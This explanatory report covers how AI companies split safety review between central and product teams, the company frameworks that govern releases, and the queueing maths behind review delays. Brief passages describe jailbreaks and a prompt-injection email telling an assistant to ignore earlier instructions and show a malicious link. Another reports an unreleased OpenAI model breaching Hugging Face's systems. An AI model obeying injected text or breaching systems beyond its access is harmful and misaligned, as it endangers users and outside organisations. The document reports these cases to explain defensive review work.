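# Platform teams and product teams in AI companies: shared safety and evaluation work, release bottlenecks and bypassed reviews

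## What are platform teams and product teams, and why do AI companies centralise safety work?

Software companies commonly divide their engineers into product teams and platform teams. A product team builds and ships one product or feature and is responsible for its results. A platform team provides tools or services that many product teams use. Large AI companies organise safety work in the same way, with central groups that build test tools, supply specialists and have some of the power to approve releases.

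Microsoft's Copilot Cowork went through such a system in 2026. Cowork is an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, inside the company's office software. It can send emails or book meetings when a user asks in ordinary language. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), this ability to act for the user triggered a "Sensitive Use" review, an extra examination that the company's Office of Responsible AI gives to high-impact uses. The reviewers worked with the AI Red Team, a central group that does red teaming, in which people or programs test a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Together they identified the main risks. Users might "jailbreak" Cowork by writing a prompt that gets it to ignore its safety rules. An outsider might hide instructions in an email or web page for Cowork to read and obey. Cowork might also produce harmful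 content or make mistakes.

The product team then ran its own evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) against those risks and added safeguards. Cowork must get the user's explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the original instructions already gave permission. A limited group of customers got the agent in late March, and general release followed in June. The product team did much of the testing, but people outside it identified the risks and ran the review. Those people also handled work from other teams. In the twelve months to June 2026, the Sensitive Uses staff received more than 450 cases, and Microsoft put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through some form of pre-release review.

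### The four team types

Much of the vocabulary for these arrangements comes from *Team Topologies*, a book by Matthew Skelton and Manuel Pais on how software organisations should divide their work. *What are the core team types in Team Topologies?*, also by Skelton and Pais, starts with the "stream-aligned" team, which most people call a product team. It handles one stream of work all the way to the customer. Such a team now has to test, release and run its software as well as write it. That is a lot for a few people to keep track of, and the other three types of team exist to reduce the load. An enabling team consists of experts who work alongside a product team until it has learnt a skill it lacked, such as test automation. A complicated-subsystem team looks after a component that requires a doctorate or many years of experience in a niche technology. A platform team runs internal services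 and treats the company's other developers as its customers. Skelton and Pais want the thinnest platform that meets the need, which may be just a wiki page listing the approved cloud services.

Evan Bottcher (2018), in *What I Talk About When I Talk About Platforms*, defined a platform as self-service tools, interfaces, knowledge and support that a company arranges as "a compelling internal product". Self-service is the most important part of that definition, because a product team should get what it needs without filing a ticket and waiting for someone to pick it up. Bottcher had seen the opposite at an Australian financial firm, where separate groups owned the application servers, operating systems, databases, network and firewalls, and a small change could take months. The firm first built a portal where teams could order a virtual machine, but this did little to speed up delivery because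 they still had to raise a ticket to install software on the machine or connect it to a network.

Platform teams are now common. By 2025, 76% of organisations had a dedicated one, according to DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. But safety work fits awkwardly into this way of organising teams. In Team Topologies' *Key Concepts*, product teams make no hand-offs to other teams, and none of the four team types has the job of stopping another team's release. The same page warns against hybrid types. Bottcher adds that a platform team ideally does not know which applications run on its platform. A safety team, however, has to know whether a model will be writing short stories or summarising patient records, because the harm it is looking for depends on the use.

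### Tools, labour and gates

The term "central safety team" can refer to a team that provides tools, one that provides expert labour, or one that acts as a gate, which is a check that a release must pass before it goes ahead. Companies rarely distinguish between these roles.

Google's Launch Coordination Engineering team held all three roles, though it worked on the reliability of new products rather than on AI. According to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, the team's engineers provided labour by auditing new services and telling developers what to fix, and acted as a gate by signing off launches they judged safe. They also kept a checklist that paired questions with actions. For example, if users could abuse a service, its developers should limit how many requests each user could send, using a shared system that the checklist identified. Kirsch (2017) reports in *Reliable Launches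 at Scale* that the team later automated the checklist into a self-service tool that other teams reused.

Microsoft's AI Red Team combines two of the roles. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), written from inside the team, describes how its specialists attack products by hand. It also describes PyRIT, a free software framework the team built because the growing number of products had made fully manual testing impractical. The red team is responsible only for finding risks, while product teams have the resources and the duty to fix them.

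The roles respond very differently to growth. A thousand teams can run the same tool on the same afternoon, but expert labour is limited because each operation takes someone days or weeks. A gate can delay a release even when the check takes only an hour, because the team has to wait for a reviewer. Bottcher argues that a platform "cannot stand on a mandate alone" and needs a little competition, so that teams which dislike it can go elsewhere. A gate has no such competition because it is mandatory, so teams that dislike it can only put up with it or bypass it. Google found that engineers tend to sidestep a process they consider too burdensome, especially when they are already rushing to launch. DORA lists the same behaviour among the common failures of platform teams that act as gatekeepers.

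### Bypass and override

A release can reach users without a reviewer's approval through a bypass or an override. A bypass is a release, or a change to one, that goes ahead without the clearance the company's rules require. An override happens when a reviewer does the check and objects, but someone with the authority to proceed decides to do so anyway.

Cowork can illustrate the difference between a bypass and an override, though nothing suggests that either happened there. It would have been a bypass if the rules required a finished Sensitive Use review before any customer got the agent, and the product team had switched it on while the review was still open. It would have been an override if the reviewers had finished and objected, and an executive with the power to decide had released Cowork anyway. Users might have met the same product in both cases, but the override would have left a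 finding and the name of the person who chose to set it aside, whereas a bypass may leave no finding at all.

Some companies' rules allow leaders to override safety advice. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended the safeguards that a powerful model needed before deployment. OpenAI's leadership could approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversaw the decision. OpenAI overhauled its controls in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

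### How AI models differ from ordinary software

Most thinking about platforms assumes software that does the same thing every time. A conventional test passes if the output for a given input matches the right answer. Language and image models can answer the same prompt differently on each run, so a test estimates how often something goes wrong, and the estimate depends on how many times the tester runs the prompt.

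Before releasing its image generator MAI-Image-2 in spring 2026, Microsoft had people review more than 2,000 generated images, in addition to running automated tests. The reviewers found very few that might be harmful, and those were ambiguous, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Further testing showed that such images appeared sporadically, with no pattern pointing to a particular fault. Even a review this large can miss rare faults. If a fault appears independently in one image out of 1,000, the chance that 2,000 images contain no example of it is 0.999 to the power of 2,000, or about 14%. For a fault that appears once in 10,000 images, the chance is about 82%. At that rate, a service that makes a million images a day would produce about 100 faulty ones daily.

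A second difference is that many products use the same model. MAI-Image-2 runs in Bing Image Creator, a consumer application, and customers can also build it into their own software through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers. Somebody has to test the model once and then test each product, because a product can add risks of its own. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends an email with a hidden instruction to ignore earlier instructions and show a malicious link. The model has difficulty telling instructions from data in any product, but this attack is possible only because the assistant lets strangers send text to the model.

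Small changes can also have wide effects. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant. (A system prompt is the standing text that a model receives before the user's words.) The instruction set a limit of 25 words between actions and, as a rule, 100 words in a final answer. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one evaluation showed a drop of 3%. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it. Since early March, users had also reported other problems caused by two earlier changes, and the company had at first found those reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback.

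Changes to training can spread even further, into products that nobody meant to change. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of using goblins and gremlins in metaphors to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. The reward signal for that personality tended to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. During training, though, mentions rose in nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt, and later models learnt partly from text that earlier ones had written. OpenAI retired the personality in March, but GPT-5.5, which was in training before the company found the cause, still showed the habit in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. This habit was harmless, but harmful ones could spread the same way, and a team that watches only its own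 product would have trouble seeing where they come from.

### What a central team buys, and what it costs

The most practical reason to centralise safety work is that experts are scarce. Skelton and Pais justify specialist teams because there are too few specialists to put one in every product team, and it would cost too much even if there were enough. Central AI safety teams are short of experts too. Microsoft, for example, brought in eight outside firms and government institutes for biological, chemical and cyber weapons and other high-severity risks.

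Centralising this work also makes standards consistent. Kirsch credits Google's common checklist with making launch reviews reproducible, so that the outcome depended less on which engineer did the review. If every product team wrote its own test for advice about self-harm, for example, executives could not compare a pass in one product with a pass in another.

Another reason to centralise safety work is to make it independent of launch targets. A product team is responsible for shipping, and its members may have spent a year working on the product they are supposed to find fault with. Google employed its launch engineers within its reliability organisation and gave them incentives to put reliability above other concerns. Microsoft's AI Red Team also works independently of the product teams, according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). This independence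 is limited, because testers and product teams still work for the same executives, and OpenAI's 2025 rules left the final decision to leadership.

The last reason to centralise is that it saves money by avoiding duplicated work. Once Google had a shared system for limiting requests, it replaced long sections of its launch checklist with a single line telling developers to use that system. Similarly, a company can build one good jailbreak evaluation and run it on fifty products, instead of having fifty teams each build their own, most of which would be worse.

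The drawback of a central team is its distance from the product. Its members see many systems but know each one less well than the people who built it. For example, one worry about Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, was that a user might describe calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight. A general-purpose test for harmful content would not have caught that omission. The product's team turned to more than 250 licensed clinicians, as well as members of the public, to judge its safety and usefulness.

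Platform teams also face competing priorities. Will Larson's *Maintaining platform-product fit* describes how internal platforms drift towards the needs of the company's oldest and largest product, leaving newer products with controls meant for problems they will not have for years. It also describes a loop in which the company adds products, the platform team falls behind, product teams complain to leadership, and leadership cuts the platform's budget, until each product team builds its own substitute. Larson is writing about infrastructure, but safety teams are vulnerable to the same loop because their benefit is also indirect and hard to measure when they compete with product teams for staff.

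The most visible drawback is waiting. Bottcher uses the term "backlog coupling" for when an item on one team's list of work cannot move until another team, with different priorities, has dealt with a matching item on its own list. His colleagues followed hundreds of tasks through a delivery centre at an Australian telecommunications company. Tasks that had to wait for another team took 10 to 12 times as long, from start to finish, as tasks that one team could complete alone. The tasks that involved several teams were probably larger or harder to begin with, so waiting may not explain the whole difference, but even a fraction of it would matter to a team that ships every week.

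### The federated alternative

Companies can avoid some of these drawbacks by having product groups do the safety work themselves under common rules. The central team writes the rules, maintains the tools and reserves its own experts for the worst risks. Microsoft's 2025 report describes this split for manual red teaming. The AI Red Team tests the models and products that Microsoft has designated as high risk. The teams that build the other models and products generally do their own red teaming, with guidance and tools from the experts, and Microsoft reviews their work when it assesses whether the product is ready to launch. Microsoft also relies on "champions", members of the product groups whom the central team trains to handle routine safety questions within their groups.

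Federation differs from giving every team full autonomy. Bottcher worked at an Australian technology company that let each product team choose and run nearly all of its own infrastructure. Most of the waiting disappeared, and engineers liked the responsibility. But every team now had to research the same decisions and maintain its own version of the same systems, and people could no longer move easily between teams. The company eventually began to build a common set of defaults. The case for common rules is stronger in safety, because weak safety tests hurt users, and other products too if the fault is in a model they share, whereas a clumsy logging system mostly hurts the team that uses it.

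In a federated system, the teams that know a product best test it. After launching its first model, the Microsoft team behind the company's image generators built its own safety evaluation platform to complement the central tests, and used it for the second model. Federation sacrifices some independence, because the people who test also want to ship. A central reviewer who reads their results at the end sees only the attacks they thought of trying. The "high risk" label therefore matters a great deal, because it determines whether outsiders will attack a product at all, and somebody has to apply it before most of the testing has begun.

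## How do the large AI companies divide this work?

Microsoft and OpenAI both put safety specialists in central groups, but the specialists' workloads are very different. Microsoft reviews thousands of products and features a year, from image generators to office assistants. OpenAI's best-documented process covers a much smaller number of powerful models and deals with very large-scale harm. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's published rules are also organized around the model rather than the product.

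Much of what outsiders know comes from safety frameworks, in which companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and new laws increasingly use them to hold companies to account. A framework describes what should happen before a release, so it is weak evidence of what happened before any particular one.

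### Microsoft

A board committee follows Microsoft's responsible AI programme, and the Responsible AI Council oversees it in quarterly meetings led by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott. The council includes corporate vice presidents from across the business, including engineering and sales. According to Microsoft's 2026 report, leaders in each division put policy changes into practice, with help from the champions in the product groups. The Office of Responsible AI runs the Sensitive Use reviews and defines the uses that the company restricts.

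Everyone works from Microsoft's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped to rewrite it in the year to mid-2026. Microsoft had spent the previous three years adding separate guidance for generative AI, for systems that remember their users and for agents that operate a computer. The new version sets core requirements for models, for the platforms on which developers build and for finished applications. It adds scenario requirements for particular cases, such as agents or very capable models. For example, a team building a chatbot that people might treat as a friend would have to meet the core requirements for applications as well as a policy on sensitive interactions, which includes setting boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement. When a new kind of risk appears, Microsoft can add or change a scenario without rewriting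 the rest.

A product team starts by answering a few factual questions about what it is building. Software uses the answers to assign a risk level and the matching requirements. People with no safety training can get a first idea of their product's risk, and central staff don't have to sort every case by hand. However, the risk level depends on answers from the people who want to ship the product. Microsoft has added quality checks to catch releases that are given the wrong requirements, but its description of the checks gives no error rate.

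The questions are useful only if engineers understand the risks they are describing, so Microsoft also trains its engineers. More than 3,000 of them attended workshops on threat modelling for agents, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system or how it might go wrong. Responsible AI sessions in an internal machine learning programme had more than 4,000 attendees in the first part of 2026.

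Microsoft sends a product to Sensitive Use review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that decides who gets priority for healthcare would qualify. So would a factory safety alarm, because people may rely on it to avoid injury. The reviewers have handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, about a quarter of them in the twelve months to June 2026. Agents and similar autonomous features accounted for more than 30% of that year's cases. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, so the reviewers' workload depends on what Microsoft's sales and consulting staff agree to build as well as on the company's product launches.

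In 2025 the Office of Responsible AI set up an Emerging Technologies programme to give teams early guidance on capabilities that don't have rules yet, such as memory and computer use. The guidance can later become part of the Standard.

At Microsoft, central teams add their own tests to those run by product teams when a technology is high-impact, a category that covers the more capable general-purpose models and anything that meets the company's Sensitive Use criteria. Much of this central testing is automated. Microsoft has a shared platform for measuring risks and a newer tool that turns a written definition of a risk into test questions and a way to score the answers, with policy and subject experts involved.

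Attacks by human experts are much scarcer. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the AI Red Team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. They found that automation could cover more risks, but that people were still needed for tests requiring specialist knowledge, cultural understanding or emotional intelligence. This limits how much more the team can test with better tools. In 2025 it carried out more than 100 operations, and Microsoft says testing increased 1.5 times over the previous year. That was about one operation for every 25 generative AI reviews, although the two counts cover different twelve-month periods and one operation can include several products. The red team clearly cannot attack most of what Microsoft releases. The company also hired ten outside firms with general red-teaming skills, besides the specialists it used for the most severe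 risks.

Microsoft checks a model separately from the products that use it. The developers of its first image generator, MAI-Image-1, began by testing the model without safety filters. As with nearly any image generator, some hostile prompts produced harmful pictures. The developers added filters, attacked the system again with an internal set of prompts, and then tried a public benchmark. In a final check on child safety, they found that a prompt such as "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce images of children even though it didn't mention them. They made the filter more sensitive and accepted that it would block some innocent images.

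MAI-Image-2 went through another round of central tests before outside developers could use it on Foundry. In response to those tests, the team added filters and stricter rules for images involving children. Bing Image Creator then needed its own safeguards, including an automated judge that checks images after the model generates them. Because MAI-Thinking-1 is a text model that can answer questions and carry out tasks in many kinds of product, its developers considered a longer list of risks, including misuse for cyberattacks and what could go wrong when the model acted as an agent.

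For the image models, "assessment teams" reviewed the results at each checkpoint, but the 2026 report does not name a person or body that approves an ordinary release. Outsiders therefore cannot tell who at Microsoft could override a reviewer.

The rules are clearer for the most dangerous cases. The Standard's chapter on other companies' AI applications prohibits Microsoft from deploying them for any use in a restricted category. In its 2025 report, Microsoft also committed to further review of any model that posed a high or critical risk in areas such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to pausing development and deployment if it could not reduce the risk enough. In the least dangerous cases, a product team can decide for itself whether to deploy. The group behind Ask Microsoft, an assistant on the company's website, runs automated safety tests and halts deployment if the results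 fall short.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers only the most severe harms. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI defined these as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracked three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself.

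OpenAI handles lesser harms through other channels. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes "safety systems" teams that assess harmful content and other risks. The company also tests for risks specific to each product. Model developers, product teams and risk reviewers look at the results. These channels probably handle most problems that ordinary users would notice, but OpenAI describes them in much less detail than its process for catastrophic risk.

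The *Preparedness Framework* applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and to major new agents even if only its own staff will use them. A significant change to an existing model can also trigger a new review, such as letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). If a model fell below the danger threshold, smaller or adapted versions of it normally need no extra safeguards unless OpenAI has reason to think their abilities have grown significantly. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

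OpenAI's review begins with automated tests. For each test, the company chooses in advance a score that would suggest the model has reached a dangerous level of ability. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, receives the results in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or has not reached that level, or ask for a "deep dive", such as red teaming by experts or a laboratory study. OpenAI adopted this mixture of quick tests and slower checks partly because it was releasing models more often.

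A model that crosses the threshold also needs a Safeguards Report, which describes how someone could use the model to cause severe harm, or how the model could cause it by itself, and gives evidence that the planned protections would work. The group may recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the protections inadequate and suggest better ones. Many launches can reuse protections tested in earlier launches.

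The "leadership" that has the final say is the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Under the framework, leaders can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" a launch. If leaders released a model against the group's advice, that would be an override. Releasing it without waiting for the advice would not count as a bypass, because OpenAI's rules allow it.

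Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information. That makes it harder for leaders to quietly ignore a warning. But the leaders the group advises still decide who sits in it, and only the board can overrule them.

OpenAI now also has legal duties, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, explains how it complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. This framework sets a much lower threshold for serious harm, which includes an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough protection. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why and which foreseeable conditions might change that judgement. OpenAI's American operating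 company is responsible for complying with the Californian law, while the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees risk for European purposes. The document refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who approves a deployment.

OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The news came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, though OpenAI said the breach was not its only reason for tightening the rules. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* rated Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

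By November OpenAI had added reviews earlier in a model's life. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides that life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what it can reach. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work, and in external deployment it becomes available to people outside the company. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

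In research, OpenAI relies heavily on containment because it is less sure how the model will behave. Once employees or customers have access, the model's own behaviour and the controls around it become more important. The Hugging Face breach shows why the stages before public launch need their own checks. An unreleased model caused it, so a review just before launch would have come too late.

The Safety Advisory Group's role in these stage reviews seems looser than its role in 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* had the group assess every covered deployment, whereas decisions now "may be reviewed" with the group, and the board's safety committee oversees them. This may just be because there are more reviews, since a panel of senior leaders could not closely examine every early version of every model.

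Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. The team had assessed whether models could pose catastrophic risks, and its senior members reportedly moved to other teams to handle risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

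The two accounts may be closer than they sound, because both describe different leaders handling different risks. They differ on whether those people still form one team. This matters for capacity because a single team can more easily move people between biology and cybersecurity when work piles up in one of them.

In November OpenAI also brought in outside assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will assess its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended), its safeguards and its monitoring. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell well short of that. One of them,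 Sydney Von Arx, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time. The programme's stated purpose is to give the public a clearer view of how the company manages risk, so it adds scrutiny but leaves the release decision with OpenAI.

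Product teams have a smaller role in OpenAI's published rules than in Microsoft's. A significant new feature can trigger a review, and product teams are among those who look at test results. But neither of OpenAI's two frameworks lists product teams' duties the way Microsoft's Standard does.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind has separated the tests that help developers improve a model from the tests that inform decisions about its safety. Its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) describes evaluations run throughout and after training so that developers could follow the model's progress. People independent of the development team ran separate "assurance" evaluations. According to the company's first Gemini technical report (2023), developers never saw the assurance test data and received only general findings. If they had seen the exact questions, they might have trained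 the model, perhaps unintentionally, to pass them while leaving similar faults in place.

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reached a warning threshold for a dangerous ability needed a response plan. The company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, or Google's Trust and Compliance Council could review and approve that plan. The framework listed these councils as examples, so it was not entirely clear which one would make the final decision in a given case.

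Anthropic gave a named safety officer a share in the decision. Under the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff compiled a report on whether a new model had reached a dangerous level of ability and, if it had, another on whether the safeguards were adequate. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job was to make sure that the policy worked, received the reports and made the decision. OpenAI's 2025 rules, by contrast, let the chief executive decide alone. Before a deployment, Anthropic's two officials had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose the board, but the policy did not require them to get permission from either.

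Anthropic's 2024 policy, which it has since revised, dealt with catastrophic risks, as OpenAI's framework did. Little of it would have applied to the Claude Code instruction that made the assistant's work slightly worse in April 2026. Catching problems of that size depends on a company's ordinary product testing, which safety frameworks rarely describe.

### What the figures leave out

Microsoft publishes how many cases its reviewers receive, but much less about what happens to them. Its account of pre-release review omits the number of reviewers, the waiting times, and the number of products refused or sent back. OpenAI's two frameworks also omit these figures, as well as the size of the Safety Advisory Group. Without them, an outsider cannot tell whether 450 Sensitive Use cases a year is a manageable workload. A low refusal rate would also be hard to interpret, because reviewers may get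 a product changed without formally refusing it.

Microsoft probably has at least some of this information. Its internal tools let leaders track test results and compliance, and it publishes outcomes for security and safety problems that people report after release. In 2025, it classified 28% of those cases as "not a vulnerability". A similar breakdown for pre-release reviews would show how often the reviews change anything.

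The table compares the four companies' rules, with the years of the documents because companies revise them often.

| | Microsoft (2025–2026) | OpenAI (2025–2026) | Google DeepMind (2023–2025) | Anthropic (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who runs the tests?** | Product teams, with central testers and the AI Red Team for high-impact cases | Internal safety specialists, with outside experts for some deeper tests | Developers during training, and independent evaluators for assurance tests | Internal staff, who compile the evidence in reports |
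| **Who reviews the results?** | The Office of Responsible AI for Sensitive Uses, and assessment teams for other releases | The Safety Advisory Group for launches under the *Preparedness Framework* | Internal safety and compliance councils | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with expert feedback |
| **Who decides?** | No named final approver for ordinary releases | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision | One or more councils approve the response to a dangerous ability | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and the trust |
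| **What must product teams do?** | Answer the risk questions, run basic tests, add safeguards and monitor the product after release | No separate list of duties, but significant new features can trigger a review | The framework sets rules for models rather than product teams | The policy sets rules for models rather than product teams |

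## Why does a central review become a bottleneck when releases speed up?

Whether Microsoft's Sensitive Use reviewers can keep up with 450 cases a year depends on how many they could finish if they always had work waiting. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains how the delay depends on the gap between those two numbers. It applies to any work that arrives at uneven intervals, such as phone calls, hospital patients or new versions of a chatbot. Its most useful result for a review team is that a small rise in work can make the wait several times longer, even while the team still has spare capacity.

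### Counting what is in the queue

The arrival rate, λ (lambda), is the number of releases that product teams submit per day. The service rate, μ (mu), is the number that reviewers can finish per day when they always have work. Dividing λ by μ gives the utilisation, ρ (rho), the share of the reviewers' capacity that incoming work takes up. If product teams submit one release a day and the reviewers can finish 1.25, utilisation is 80%, and the reviewers have nothing to review for a fifth of their time.

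Two other quantities describe what the product teams experience. W is the average time a release spends in the system, from submission to decision. L is the average number of releases in the system, including any that the reviewers are working on. Little's law connects them to the arrival rate:

L = λW

*Some Important Relationships in Queueing Theory*, an MIT textbook chapter, gives a simple explanation. If releases get decisions in the order they arrive, the releases still pending when one gets its decision are those that arrived while it was pending. If it was pending for W days and λ others arrived each day, λW releases are still pending.

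Little's law holds even if submissions come in bursts or the reviewers let urgent releases jump ahead. John Little, who published the first proof in 1961, gives a shorter one in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (2011). It starts with A, the total number of days that all the releases spend in review over some period. Dividing A by the length of the period gives the average number of releases in review, and dividing A by the number of releases gives the average time each one spent there. The first average is therefore the second multiplied by λ, the number of releases per day. This works because a release waiting in the queue adds to the count and to the waiting time at the same time.

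Anyone who knows two of the three numbers can therefore work out the third. Microsoft's 450 cases a year come to about nine a week. If the average case took four weeks, about 35 would be open at any time, and if it took three months, more than 110 would be.

### How the wait grows

Little's law alone cannot predict how long a queue will be. That also requires assumptions about how releases arrive and how long reviews take. In the simplest model, releases arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so many reviews are short, a few are very long, and the time a review has already taken doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. The model also assumes that the reviewers work together on one release at a time, nobody gives up waiting, and the rates stay the same long enough for the averages to settle.

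A new release then finds, on average, L others ahead of it. Each needs 1/μ days, and so does the new release itself, so W = (L + 1)/μ. Replacing L with λW and rearranging gives:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

The delay depends on the spare capacity, the difference between what the reviewers could finish and what arrives.

If a company has twenty product teams and each submits one release every 20 working days, its reviewers receive an average of one release per day. They can finish 1.25 per day, which leaves spare capacity of 0.25. A release therefore takes an average of 1/0.25 = 4 days from submission to the end of review, and an average of four releases are waiting or under review at any time. The review itself takes 0.8 of those days, and the release waits for the other 3.2.

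Now suppose the teams get better tools and submit 20% more releases. Spare review capacity falls from 0.25 to 0.05 releases a day, and the average time in review rises from 4 days to 20. The number of releases in review rises from 4 to 24.

| Releases arriving per day | Utilisation | Average days in review | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 64% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 1.0 | 80% | 4 | 4 |
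| 1.1 | 88% | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 1.2 | 96% | 20 | 24 |
| 1.24 | 99% | 100 | 124 |
| 1.25 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

At 1.25 releases a day, the reviewers have just enough capacity on average. But they can't recover the time they lose when there is no release to review, so the queue keeps growing. This limit doesn't depend on the exponential distribution. According to Technion's lecture notes *Non-Parametric Models of a Service System*, a queue with any combination of random arrival gaps and service times stabilizes only if the arrival rate, λ, is lower than the service rate, μ.

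The figures in the table are long-run averages, and a queue this close to its limit takes many months to reach them. A company might start releasing more often in January, see tolerable delays in the spring, and find them still getting worse in the autumn even though submissions haven't risen further.

Cutting the review team can greatly lengthen reviews, even if reviewers are idle one day in five. In the original example, losing 10% of capacity would double the average time in review, from 4 days to 8. A small increase in capacity can likewise shorten reviews considerably. With 1.2 releases arriving a day, the company could get back to 4 days by increasing its review capacity by 16%, provided it could find enough reviewers.

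Hiring only enough people to match the new work is risky, as First National City Bank discovered in the late 1960s. *Multi-Server Queues* (2005), a set of notes from Technion, uses the bank as an exam question. One clerk could process 800 transactions a day, so managers hired another whenever the daily load grew by 800. The spare capacity stayed at one clerk however large the department became, so in the notes' version of the problem, utilisation climbs from 50% with two clerks to 98% with 51. Work began to arrive faster than the bank could hire, and some departments fell two or three weeks behind. In theory, a large department that shares its work perfectly can run at 98% with little delay. According to the notes, the backlog built up because the bank had no electronic way to share work like that, and its clerks probably couldn't have kept up such a pace all day.

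### When some reviews are much longer than others

The simple model fixes how much arrivals and review times vary. An approximation from the mathematician John Kingman's work in 1961 lets them vary by any amount. The average wait before a review begins is roughly:

average review time × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (Ca² + Cs²)/2

Ca and Cs are the coefficients of variation (standard deviation divided by average) of the gaps between arrivals and the review times, respectively. Both equal 1 in the simple model, so the last factor is 1 and the wait in the original example is still 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 days. If releases arrived at equal intervals and every review took the same time, both would be zero and no release would wait. The formula is exact when arrivals are completely random, and for other patterns it becomes more accurate as utilisation approaches 100%. It still assumes that each gap and each review time is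 independent of the others.

AI releases vary greatly in how much review they need. Suppose nine in ten are small changes that need 0.3 days of review, and the tenth is a new model or agent that needs 5.3 days. The average review still takes 0.8 days and utilisation is still 80%, but Cs² rises from 1 to about 3.5, and the average wait rises from 3.2 days to 7.2. A team whose change needs only a couple of hours of review now waits more than a week, mostly because a very long review is sometimes ahead of it. This is one reason for companies to sort releases by risk before they join the queue.

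### Splitting the reviewers into separate queues

Splitting a central team into separate review groups can make reviews slower, even if the total number of reviewers stays the same. In the original example, the company could divide its reviewers into five groups, each serving four product teams. Each group would receive 0.2 releases a day and could finish 0.25, so utilisation would stay at 80%. But the average time in review would be 1/(0.25 − 0.2) = 20 days, the same as if the central team had stayed together and submissions had risen by 20%.

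*Lecture 8*, a set of notes on computer networks, shows that dividing a data link's capacity among n separate channels multiplies the average delay by n.

Some of the extra time comes from slower reviews. In the model, the whole team working together finishes a release in 0.8 days, while a fifth of the team needs four days. The rest comes from reviewers being idle while releases wait for another group. *Lecture 8* gives a formula for several servers that can separate the two effects. If the five groups worked separately but took releases from one shared list, the average time, including waiting, would be about 6.2 days. Slower reviews therefore add only 2.2 days to the original average of four, and the separate lists add nearly 14.

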